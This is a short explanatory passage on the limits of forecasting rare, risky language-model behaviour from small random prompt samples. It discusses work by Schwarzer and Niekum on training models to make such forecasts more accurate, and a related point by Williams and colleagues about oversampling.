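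Selection bias cannot explain that error, because Schwarzer and Niekum split the prompts into the two groups at random. A random test set can still be too small to contain a rare and unusually risky kind of prompt. In another of their experiments, such prompts made up 0.32 percent of the total. A test set of 44 prompts would include at least one of them about 13 percent of the time, and a set of 891 would do so about 94 percent of the time. If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind, no method that uses only the common ones can forecast the worst case.

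Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead, by training it until forecasts from small samples become more accurate. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error to about a third. But the training requires large sets of prompts that include the rare kind, so it cannot help with a danger that nobody has thought to include. Williams and colleagues see a similar limit to oversampling when a new model gains new abilities, because conversations with older models may contain nothing that would trigger its new failures.
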